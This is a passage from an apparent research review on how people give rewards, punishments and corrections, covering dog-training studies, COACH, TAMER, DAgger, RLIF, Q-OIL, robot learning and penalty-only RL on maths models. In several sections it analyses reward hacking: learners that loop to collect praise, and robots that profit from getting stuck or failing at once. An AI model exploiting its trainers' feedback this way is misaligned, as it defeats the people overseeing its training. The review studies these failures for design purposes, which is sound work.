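Most participants followed one of two strategies. Seventeen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any step onto the path, even away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth. Only one person's scores would have worked for a reward-maximising dog. The others had not simply assumed that dogs ignore the future, since 92% of participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

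The second experiment had 37 people train one dog over eight game days. They believed the dog was responding to them, but Ho and colleagues had fixed its moves in advance. It moved at random for two days, improved, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The average total for the loop was now +0.67, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. Trainers had reduced their rewards for correct steps as the dog improved, though not to zero. Their ratings of its ability closely followed its programmed skill, with an average correlation of 0.93, so they kept rewarding steps that they knew it had mastered.

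### Learners that exploit the praise

An experiment with a scripted dog can't show whether trainers would stop once a learner began to exploit them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the 2015 data and added experiments with learners that responded to feedback.

They first checked whether people use physical feedback differently from verbal feedback. Half of 80 new participants could use only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and half could use only scolding and praise. At least one loop had a positive total for 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second. Another 41 people then watched a single dog perform perfectly for seven days, and they reduced their rewards slowly. By the end, the six-step loop was worth +0.19 on average, not statistically distinguishable from zero,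 but a correct step along the path still earned about 0.43.

Three further experiments, with 180 people each, used six learning algorithms. Four of them maximised total reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a behaviour the teacher might have in mind, $h$ is the history of the training so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Praise raises the probability of every candidate behaviour that includes the praised action. Repeated praise makes the learner more certain, but the learner gains nothing by going back to repeat an action just to collect more praise.

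Trainers taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path. Only the two that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house, while the others tended to stay outside and collect praise. Trainers saw this and believed that a bonus depended on the result, but they didn't cut their rewards any faster for the learners that were exploiting them. In one experiment they gave slightly more to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting praise. All six algorithms could learn the task when simulated teachers saved their rewards for the house. The pattern also held when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

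Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues had argued in an earlier theoretical paper, *Social is special* (2017), that learners *should* treat them as communication. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing that way after the mentor stops reading the work, whereas a learner that only sought praise would stop.

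### Short-sighted learners

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) offer a less social explanation in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*. They recruited 791 people to teach dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog started beside the door and had to learn to go right from every tile, so the trainer first had to coax it away from the door and then teach it to go back. Each tile allowed only two moves, so punishing one also revealed that the other was correct.

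| Learner | Dogs trained successfully within 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Q-learner, $\gamma = 0$ | 47–51% |
| Q-learner, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 47% |
| Q-learner, $\gamma = 0.45$ | 35–37% |
| Q-learner, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 22–25% |
| Two learners that treat feedback as a signal of correctness | 26–33% |

(The ranges cover versions with and without a live preview of how each score would change the dog's estimates. The preview made no significant difference to the success rate.)

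People did best with a Q-learner that ignored the future, and clearly worse with the kind of learner that had performed best in the 2019 experiments. Chuang and colleagues show that their two signal-reading learners are mathematically equivalent to Q-learners that ignore the future and keep a running sum or average of past feedback. None of these short-sighted learners can learn to repeat a loop of actions to collect more reward. The Q-learners in the experiment replaced 90% of an old estimate each time a new score arrived, while the signal-reading learners kept all past feedback, which probably hurt them in a task where the trainer had to reverse an earlier lesson.

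Both sets of experiments are consistent with people expecting a learner to respond to the latest score and not plan around future ones. It is harder to tell from this kind of data whether people also expect the learner to infer what they mean, because a short-sighted learner with no model of the teacher can do just as well.

### Punishment as a message

If feedback is a message, a punishment should not need to hurt the recipient. *Punishment* reports four experiments in which people expected a punishment that imposed no loss on the recipient to work as well as one that did, provided that it communicated a message. In some situations they preferred the punishment without a loss. They also expected learning to depend on how easily the recipient could infer the message. The experiments measured people's beliefs about how others learn and did not test whether anyone learned better.

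What people infer from feedback can even reverse its effect. Ho and colleagues cite work by Meyer in which people took praise well and criticism badly when they thought the teacher didn't know their ability. When they thought the teacher did know, they took praise badly and criticism well, presumably because praise for an easy success suggests low expectations. A policy-gradient update includes no such inference, and doubling a penalty doubles the step away from the punished action, whatever the trainer meant to convey.

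### The same move, praised and punished

Even when a score is meant as a message, it need not have a fixed meaning of "right" or "wrong". In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told trainers that their virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing certain tiles. For two rounds, a bad dog walked straight across the forbidden tiles, an alright dog took a safe detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the trainers scored its first step from −50 to +50.

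| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

These scores make more sense as comparisons with the dog's previous behavior, which is close to the definition of an advantage. They would be contradictory for an algorithm that treats each score as a fixed judgment of the action. The match with advantage is imperfect, because a dog that always takes the detour has an advantage of about zero when it takes it again, yet trainers punished that dog at least as harshly as the one that had got worse. (The difference between those two groups was not significant.) Trainers seem to have compared the step with both the ideal route and the dog's record.

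### COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that treats human feedback as an advantage, which is a measure of how much better or worse an action was than expected. In a standard actor-critic method, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their advantages. In COACH, the trainer replaces the critic, and the trainer's score becomes the multiplier in the policy-gradient rule. If the scores equal the advantages, training converges to a local optimum. COACH doesn't add up future scores, so praise further along the path can't make a detour through the garden worthwhile.

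Under this reading of feedback, a trainer can reward an action early and punish it later. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 while the learner nearly always chooses the worst action, and about −5 once it nearly always chooses the best. The best action's advantage shrinks from about +10 towards zero as the learner chooses it more often, so the trainer can stop praising it.

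TAMER, an earlier algorithm by Knox and Stone, treats feedback as a lasting judgement. It fits a model to predict the score a person would give each action in each situation, then chooses the action with the highest predicted score. Because it considers only the next score, it avoids the reward loops. MacGlashan and colleagues report that Knox had also found these loops when algorithms treated human feedback as an ordinary reward.

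Praise can make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues first taught a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded this once, it moved forward. The rapid rewards had added up to a high predicted score for staying. The single reward was lower than that prediction, so TAMER lowered the predicted score for staying below the one for moving. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

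In a wider trial, COACH learned five behaviours on this robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simplest but failed on the two that required combining or extending earlier lessons. The trainer was a member of the research team and deliberately reduced the praise over time, a strategy that COACH supports and TAMER does not. The trial is therefore a good demonstration of COACH but a weak comparison of the two algorithms. COACH also does not correct for people's excess praise, so an encouraging "good try" after a wrong move makes that move more likely.

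### What silence means

Trainers often give no feedback. COACH makes no update when the score is zero, whereas GRPO's group baseline can turn a zero into a penalty. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, Loftin and colleagues' SABL algorithm treats feedback as evidence about the desired behaviour and can also learn how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment, which makes a lack of feedback informative too.

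Suppose right and wrong moves are equally common, and a trainer praises 80% of the right ones and punishes 30% of the wrong ones. The trainer is then silent after 20% of right moves and 70% of wrong ones, so a move followed by silence has a 22% chance of being right. If the trainer instead praises 30% of right moves and punishes 80% of wrong ones, a move followed by silence has a 78% chance of being right.

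A trainer's habits can also change during training. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which people gave less feedback as the learner improved, so silence late in training may mean that the learner is doing well. SABL would miss this change because it assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current behaviour. Thomaz and colleagues expected a similar decline in Sophie's Kitchen, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, apparently because trainers had realised that the rewards were working.

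### Larger learners

Most of the learners in these experiments were scripted or had only a few dozen numbers to adjust. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to a neural network that played Minecraft from raw pixels. The network learned simple tasks with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback, but the feedback trained only its last layers. The layers that processed the image had been trained beforehand on unlabelled pictures and stayed frozen.

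These experiments are therefore good evidence about how people give feedback, but they tell us little about how a language model, with billions of shared parameters, would generalise from it. They do suggest a problem for any system that stores and reuses human scores. If a score compares an action with what the learner was doing at the time, it goes out of date as the learner improves. For example, someone used to a poor model might praise a middling answer that someone used to a good model would criticise. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users could go out of date in the same way. Arumugam and colleagues reused stored feedback and weighted each old action by the usual ratio of its current probability to its original probability. This corrects for changes in how likely the learner is to choose the action, but not for changes in how the trainer would score it.

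## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

A robot's wrong move changes the situation it faces next, and may leave it in one that no demonstration covers. Corrections can show the robot what to do after its own mistakes. They are therefore more useful to a learner that acts in sequence than to one that answers separate arithmetic questions, where a wrong answer doesn't change the next question.

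### Errors that compound

Suppose a learner copies an expert and chooses wrongly once in a thousand steps, as long as it stays in situations the expert visited. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in a task of 100 steps. If a mistake instead leads it to situations the expert never visited, where it gets every remaining step wrong, the average is about 4.9. For a task of 200 steps, that average rises to about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of errors.

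*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. If a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary demonstrations. The learner then acts by itself, and the expert labels the states it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The trainer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains on everything and repeats. The learner's total penalty now exceeds the expert's by an amount that grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $T$ is the length of the task, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to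 the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays constant and the excess grows linearly with $T$. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space. A learner that copied a human driver kept falling off, and more demonstration laps didn't help because they were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the copying learner often got stuck against obstacles because its expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so the data contained no examples of Mario right next to an obstacle. DAgger added those examples after the learner itself got stuck.

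These comparisons isolate the value of asking about the right situations. Both learners received the same kind of label from the same expert, in similar amounts, and neither received a penalty. (Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models.)

### Penalising the need for help

DAgger copies the expert, including the expert's weaknesses. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way around this, based on the observation that a mistake is often easier to spot than to correct well. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, when it would do better to avoid near-collisions in the first place.

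Luo and colleagues compared RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) with DAgger and a more practical variant, HG-DAgger. Labelling every state is awkward while a robot is moving, so in HG-DAgger a person watches, takes over when something goes wrong and then hands back control. The policy learns to copy what the person did. RLIF instead gives a reward of −1 to the step just before the takeover and 0 to every other step, without using the task's real reward. A value function spreads the penalty to earlier steps. With their discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover 20 steps later still receives about 82% of the penalty, so the policy can learn to avoid the actions leading up to a mistake as well as the mistake itself.

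In the simulated tests, an expert policy supplied the corrective actions, and a separate value function determined when to intervene. If the value function rated the expert's action clearly above the learner's, the expert intervened with 95% probability, and otherwise with 5%. The tasks were rotating a pen with a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. Scores are success rates for the pen task and percentages of a reference expert's score for the other two.

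| Task and expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, about 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker, about 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper, about 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper, about 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

Copying a weak expert's corrections worked worse than using no corrections. On the hopper task, a policy that only copied demonstrations scored 65, while HG-DAgger, which also copies corrections, scored 25 with the 15% expert and 41 with a 40% expert.

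With the strongest experts, RLIF's lead over the best DAgger variant was smaller, at about 9 points on the pen task and 22 on the hopper. RLIF had no lead on the walker task, where it scored 109.0 and a version of HG-DAgger scored 112.7, a difference within the variation between runs. In that version, the strong expert took over at random for about 85% of all steps, so it was mostly giving good demonstrations.

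### What the penalty contained

RLIF's penalties were based on better information about the task than the corrections were, so its higher scores in the table don't by themselves show that penalties work better. On the walker task, the judge that decided when to intervene had learned from data at 110% of the reference score. RLIF could learn from that judgement even when the expert's actions were poor, whereas the DAgger variants used only the actions. Luo and colleagues also tried worse judges with the 20% expert. RLIF scored 103 with the best judge, 67 with a judge trained on data from a 60% policy, and 34 with one trained on data from a 10% policy. Even the lowest score beat DAgger's 12, but most of RLIF's advantage depended on a judge that was far better informed than the expert.

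Random timing removes nearly all the information from the penalty, and it lowered RLIF's average score across expert levels from 78 to 35 on the pen task, from 104 to 67 on the walker and from 109 to 91 on the hopper. The hopper score is still well above the 65 from copying demonstrations, so something other than the penalty must have helped. RLIF also trains on the initial demonstrations and the expert's corrective actions. The demonstrations carry a reward of zero throughout, which encourages behaviour that resembles them. RLIF's scores therefore don't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

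The learning algorithm also mattered. Luo and colleagues report a baseline that used IQL, a more cautious algorithm that avoids relying on actions absent from the data. With the same kind of judge, this baseline averaged 27 on the hopper task, while RLIF averaged 109.

They also prove an upper limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. For DAgger, the limit is the expert's shortfall plus a term that grows with the supervisor's tolerance of small mistakes and with the length of the task. For RLIF, the first part is the smaller of the expert's shortfall and that of the policy the supervisor uses to decide when to step in. This matches the intuition that someone who drives badly can still recognise bad driving. But the proof assumes that the supervisor wouldn't interrupt the expert's policy, which seems unlikely to hold when a judge at 110% is watching an expert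 at 20%. The most striking results in the table are therefore supported more by the experiments than by the theorem.

RLIF also worked on a real robot arm, with a person intervening through a 3D mouse. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance. After six rounds of training (about 20 minutes), it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching 95% success in seven rounds.

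### When people actually take over

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people react to individual bad actions, as the simulated judge does. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The quality of the robot's current action, relative to the best one available, was almost the same whether or not the person took over. People stepped in after the robot's recent progress had stalled or reversed. MacGlashan and colleagues' trainers also judged more than the latest action, scoring the same step differently depending on the dog's record.

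This is a problem for a rule that puts −1 on the last step before a takeover, since that step may be no worse than the twenty before it. In a second experiment, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed, while HG-DAgger made some progress. RLIF had earlier succeeded on the real arm, perhaps partly because the tasks there were shorter. Episodes on the arm lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds, so a takeover always came soon after the mistake that caused it. One of the simulated tasks took about 400 steps.

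People's corrections were also imperfect. They were worse than human demonstrations, and the trained robot often came to prefer a different action that worked better. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute part of this to tasks with several good solutions. For example, a person may steer the arm towards a grasp from the left when the robot has nearly learned to grasp from the right.

Their own method, Q-OIL, rewards the person's actions during a takeover instead of penalising the step before it. This creates a risk that RLIF doesn't have. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and each step of human help earns a bonus of 0.5. Ten steps of help are then worth 5, so an ordinary reinforcement learner would learn that getting stuck earns more than finishing. The same fault kept the virtual dogs circling outside the house for praise.

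Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of future reward. The first predicts only the task's reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first to predict all later reward. The bonus can therefore make the person's action look better than the alternatives in the same situation without making the situation itself look attractive. When Teegavarapu and colleagues merged the two estimates, performance fell as they raised the bonus.

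With the bonus set to zero, Q-OIL combines copying the person's actions with ordinary reinforcement learning, so comparing the two versions is a fairly clean test of what the bonus adds. On a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL completed the task in 15 of 30 attempts and the version without the bonus in none. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the version without the bonus in three. Comparing Q-OIL with RLIF is less informative about the bonus, because Q-OIL also differs from RLIF in copying the person's actions and using the task's real reward.

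### Six kinds of feedback

RLIF and DAgger use different methods to turn feedback into behaviour, which complicates comparing them. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used the same method for six kinds of feedback. They trained a reward model on each kind and then trained a new agent using that model. The ten environments included six simulated bodies that had to run, hop or swim, a robot arm and three driving tasks.

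They simulated all the feedback from expert policies and the environments' true rewards:

| Feedback | What the reward model received |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | Two stretches, with the better one marked |
| Demonstration | An expert's stretch, marked as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's stretch from the same starting point, marked as better than the original |
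| Description | The average true reward of a cluster of similar moments |
| Descriptive preference | Two such clusters, with the better one marked |

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. Comparisons, the standard choice for language models, had no special advantage. Agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the expert in three environments, but on the swimming task and with a four-legged body, agents trained on feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

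Descriptions probably succeeded because of how much information they contained. Each one included an average of the true reward, so 10,000 of them together approximate the reward function, and a person who could provide that would have little need for a reward model.

Metz and colleagues used each correction as a comparison, training the reward model to score the corrected stretch above the original. As in direct preference optimisation, only the gap between the two scores mattered. Each correction therefore included a relative penalty on the original behaviour, and the effect of that penalty can't be separated from the effect of favouring the corrected behaviour. They also discarded any simulated correction that failed to improve on the original, so they left out the bad corrections that hurt HG-DAgger.

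Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback to test robustness. Reward models trained on descriptions were the most robust, while those trained on ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially when the feedback consisted of corrections. They suggest that errors mostly reverse the ranking in pairs of nearly equal quality, so the model relies more on pairs with a clear difference.

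Reward models that agreed more closely with the true reward did not reliably produce better agents. Those for the humanoid body agreed with it less than those for other bodies, yet produced agents close to expert level. Agreement was high for the four-legged body, but the agents were mediocre. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single type on one running task, but no better than the average single type on a walking task.

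### Robots that learn from failures and corrections together

Recent robot systems usually use both penalties and corrections. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that learns from demonstrations, human takeovers and the robot's own successes and failures. The system is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Its tasks were folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

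After each batch of the robot's attempts, people mark which ones succeeded. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large negative value for failure. If the prediction improves by more than a threshold after an action, that action gets the text label "Advantage: positive". Other actions get "Advantage: negative". The robot then trains to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When deployed, it receives the positive label and produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

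The method learns from failures without directly lowering the probability of any action. Each training example raises the probability of a recorded action, given its label, so the objective has no term that can grow without limit as a bad action becomes rare. Amin and colleagues compared the method on the same stored data with a version of PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that lowers the probability of actions with negative advantages. PPO needed very tight limits on each update to stay stable and did not perform well. A third method, which mostly ignores poor actions, reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked more slowly.

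Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the tasks it completed per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. Outcome labels were enough because the robot already folded the shirt correctly some of the time.

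Amin and colleagues reserve corrections for large mistakes and for behaviour the robot wouldn't find by itself. They note that taking control from the robot is disruptive, that the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and that correcting does little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. Their system nevertheless labels every human correction as positive, because they assume that experts correct well.

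That assumption fails on humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), a project at XPENG Robotics, operators wearing motion-capture equipment took over a humanoid's whole body and hands. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hands back while they adjusted to the robot's pose. *ROVE* reports that HG-DAgger did worse than training on demonstrations alone on both test tasks, and that the resulting robot often looked hesitant. *ROVE*'s own method separates the operator's adjustment from the recovery that follows, and places the failure penalty at the boundary between them. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

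Other systems use human takeovers differently. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier system, Sirius, which copies the person's actions and also treats the takeover as evidence of how far the person trusted the robot. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of the takeover to adjust the reward, and the person's actions as examples to copy. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) limits how far the policy may stray from the person's actions, and loosens that limit in situations where those actions vary more.

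Imperfect corrections can also be combined with an imperfect reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) had a labeller review short recordings of an agent playing Atari games or driving on a motorway and suggest a better action at selected moments. Training requires the estimated value of the suggested action to exceed that of every other action by a fixed margin. If another action's value is too close, the update raises the value of the suggested action and lowers the other, so the correction penalises the other action until the gap is wide enough. Jiang and colleagues found that the corrections and the reward tended to be wrong in different situations, and that learning from both worked better than learning from either alone.

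### Corrections that could mean several things

A correction can show a robot the right movement without making its purpose clear. If someone pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge and takes a longer path, and the person could have intended any of these changes.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a person gives corrections by changing the scene rather than the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves a laptop until the motion is acceptable. Since nothing else has changed, the laptop's original position must have made the motion unacceptable.

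In the hardest test of this idea, a cup stood next to the laptop, and the robot had to learn to avoid only the laptop. No model learned this from corrections to the arm's movement, and all of them instead learned to avoid the area where the cup and laptop had originally stood. With edits to the scene, a model that represented each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the right rule. Two others avoided too wide an area, and an older method failed to connect the preference with the laptop.

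Both kinds of feedback are corrections, so they have the same sign and differ only in ambiguity. Ngui and colleagues generated the test corrections themselves, so the test does not show whether ordinary users would make equally clean edits.

### When doing nothing pays

If a training signal consists only of penalties, the best possible score is zero, and a learner may be able to get it by avoiding the task. Under RLIF, a robot that stands still scores zero unless someone takes over. The participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study probably would have taken over, because they reacted to stalled progress. If a supervisor stepped in only to prevent damage, the robot would have no incentive to move.

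Episodes that can end early create a similar incentive. The simulated hopper's episode ends when it falls. If a poor policy triggers a takeover every ten steps on average and the discount factor is 0.99, its future penalties add up to about −10, whereas falling over incurs a penalty of at most −1. RLIF's high hopper scores show that its learners did not learn to fall to avoid penalties, probably because their data included penalty-free demonstrations of hopping.

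In their proof, Luo and colleagues give +1 for every step without a takeover, which they treat as equivalent to giving 0. As with trainers' surplus praise, the added constant matters when an episode can end, because +1 per step rewards the hopper for staying upright and 0 does not.

Charging for time has the same weakness. Amin and colleagues' system and *ROVE* both deduct 1 for each step, to encourage speed, and add a large penalty for failure. Suppose finishing a task takes $T$ steps and works with probability $p$, and failure costs $C$. Trying costs $T + (1-p)C$ on average, and failing immediately costs $C$, so trying is worthwhile only if

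$$C > \frac{T}{p}$$

In a 200-step task with *ROVE*'s failure penalty of 500, a robot with less than a 40% chance of success would score better by failing at once. Both systems learn by imitating labelled examples. This partly protects them, because a robot trained this way is unlikely to fail on purpose unless its data contain quick failures labelled as good.

Inaction doesn't always come from penalties. Neither Mario nor the humanoid was trained with them. Mario stood against obstacles because the training data lacked examples of getting unstuck, and the humanoid hesitated because it had copied its operators' hesitation.

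## Reinforcement learning experiments in mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, a model can make thousands of attempts at problems, and a program can mark each one right or wrong. Researchers can then train one copy of the model only on its successes and another only on its failures. This separates the effects of positive and negative feedback more cleanly than most robot experiments do.

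### Pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt is an incomplete measure of a model that can try the same problem many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample $n$ answers to each problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

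The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ would all be wrong.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first half the time and the second 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 26%, but its pass@256 is nearly 100%, because 256 attempts almost always include a right answer to the second problem. If training raises the first success rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@256 falls to 50%. Losing the ability to solve the second problem also limits further training, since a trainer can't reward a right answer the model never produces.

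Luck affects the results when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The model made eight attempts at each problem. One copy learned only from the right answers, which scored +1, and another only from the wrong ones, which scored −1. Other copies learned from both, using GRPO or PPO. Each trained model then answered every test problem 256 times.

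| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
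| Right answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The copy trained only with penalties for wrong answers improved by 12.5 points on MATH with a single attempt per problem, nearly as much as the copies trained with GRPO and PPO. Its single-attempt score was about the same as the base model's score with two attempts, which was 76.0. With 256 attempts, the two models tied. Penalties made the model much better at finding answers it could already reach, but on this test they didn't increase the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts.

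Training on right answers gave a similar gain on a single attempt, but the trained model scored below the base model when both had more attempts. On MATH, it scored 81.6 with four attempts, against 83.7 for the base model, and was 5.7 points behind with 256.

The results at 256 attempts on the two competitions are less reliable than they look. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so the wrong-only copy's lead over the base model on AIME is only two problems. A problem also counts as solved if just one of the 256 answers is correct. With a single attempt per problem, right-only training scored slightly higher than wrong-only training on both competitions.

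Zhu and colleagues also tracked each model's entropy. Wrong-only training kept it near its starting level, right-only training made it drop quickly, and GRPO and PPO fell in between. The right-only model seems to have overfit the training problems. It soon got all eight attempts right on a larger share of them than the other models did, but it did worse than the others on the test when given many attempts.

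In the last row of the table, a right answer received +0.1 and a wrong one still received −1. This variant had the best or joint-best score on MATH for every number of attempts up to 64. The rewards outweigh the penalties only when the model gets more than ten attempts right for every one it gets wrong, so the feedback is mainly negative for most of training.

### What the model already knows

Because a penalty passes probability mainly to outputs the model already favours, it is useful only if good answers are among them.

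Zhu and colleagues' second experiment is an extreme case of this. They trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, switched off, so the model already had strong mathematical ability that it wasn't using. After wrong-only training, it scored 94.0 on MATH with one attempt, compared with 94.5 in thinking mode and 93.9 after GRPO training. Right-only training reinforced the weaker, non-thinking way the model was already answering. It brought no improvement and reduced the scores on MATH and AMC23.

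This is good evidence that penalties can bring out an ability the model already has, but not that they can teach it a new one. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted variant specifically for models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improve even when the rewards are random. Some of the 12.5-point gain may therefore come from training of almost any kind. A copy trained on random penalties would have shown how much, but the main comparison did not include one.

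### How rewards reduce variety

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of variety to two biases. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the model produces the first 30% of the time and the second 3%. In eight attempts, the first has a 94% chance of appearing at least once and the second only 22%, so training is much more likely to reinforce the first. They call this selection bias. The other, reinforcement bias, applies when both solutions earn a reward. Each one's probability then rises in proportion to its starting value, so the first gains ten times as much as the second.

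Selection bias seems the more damaging of the two. If every correct solution were rewarded, their probabilities would all grow by the same factor and none would disappear. But a correct solution that isn't sampled gets no reward, so it loses probability as the others gain it.

Training on wrong answers has the opposite effect. The most common mistakes receive the most penalties, which spreads probability more evenly across mistakes without affecting the variety of correct solutions. Gai and colleagues therefore change the reward mainly for correct answers, giving higher rewards to unusual ones. They report gains for both single and repeated attempts, of up to 6.7% on AIME 2024. An entropy bonus applied to both correct and wrong answers was less reliable. It helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many valid solutions, but hurt performance on MATH problems.

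The right-only and wrong-only objectives in Zhu and colleagues' experiment have the same average gradient, so their different results still need explaining. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the difference to the optimiser. For a token the model almost never writes, each reward pushes its probability down and each penalty pushes it up, but these pushes are so tiny that they would normally have no effect. However, most trainers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, so a tiny push that always has the same sign can produce a step as large as any other. If rewards and penalties balance, the pushes cancel. Penalties alone raise the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens together, which increases entropy, while rewards alone lower them all.

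### Evidence that failures matter

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested the value of learning from wrong answers on a different task, judging code. Each model saw two to five programs written for the same competition problem and had to pick the only fully correct one without running any of them. They compared RAFT, which trained only on the correct judgements, with GRPO, which also penalises the wrong ones.

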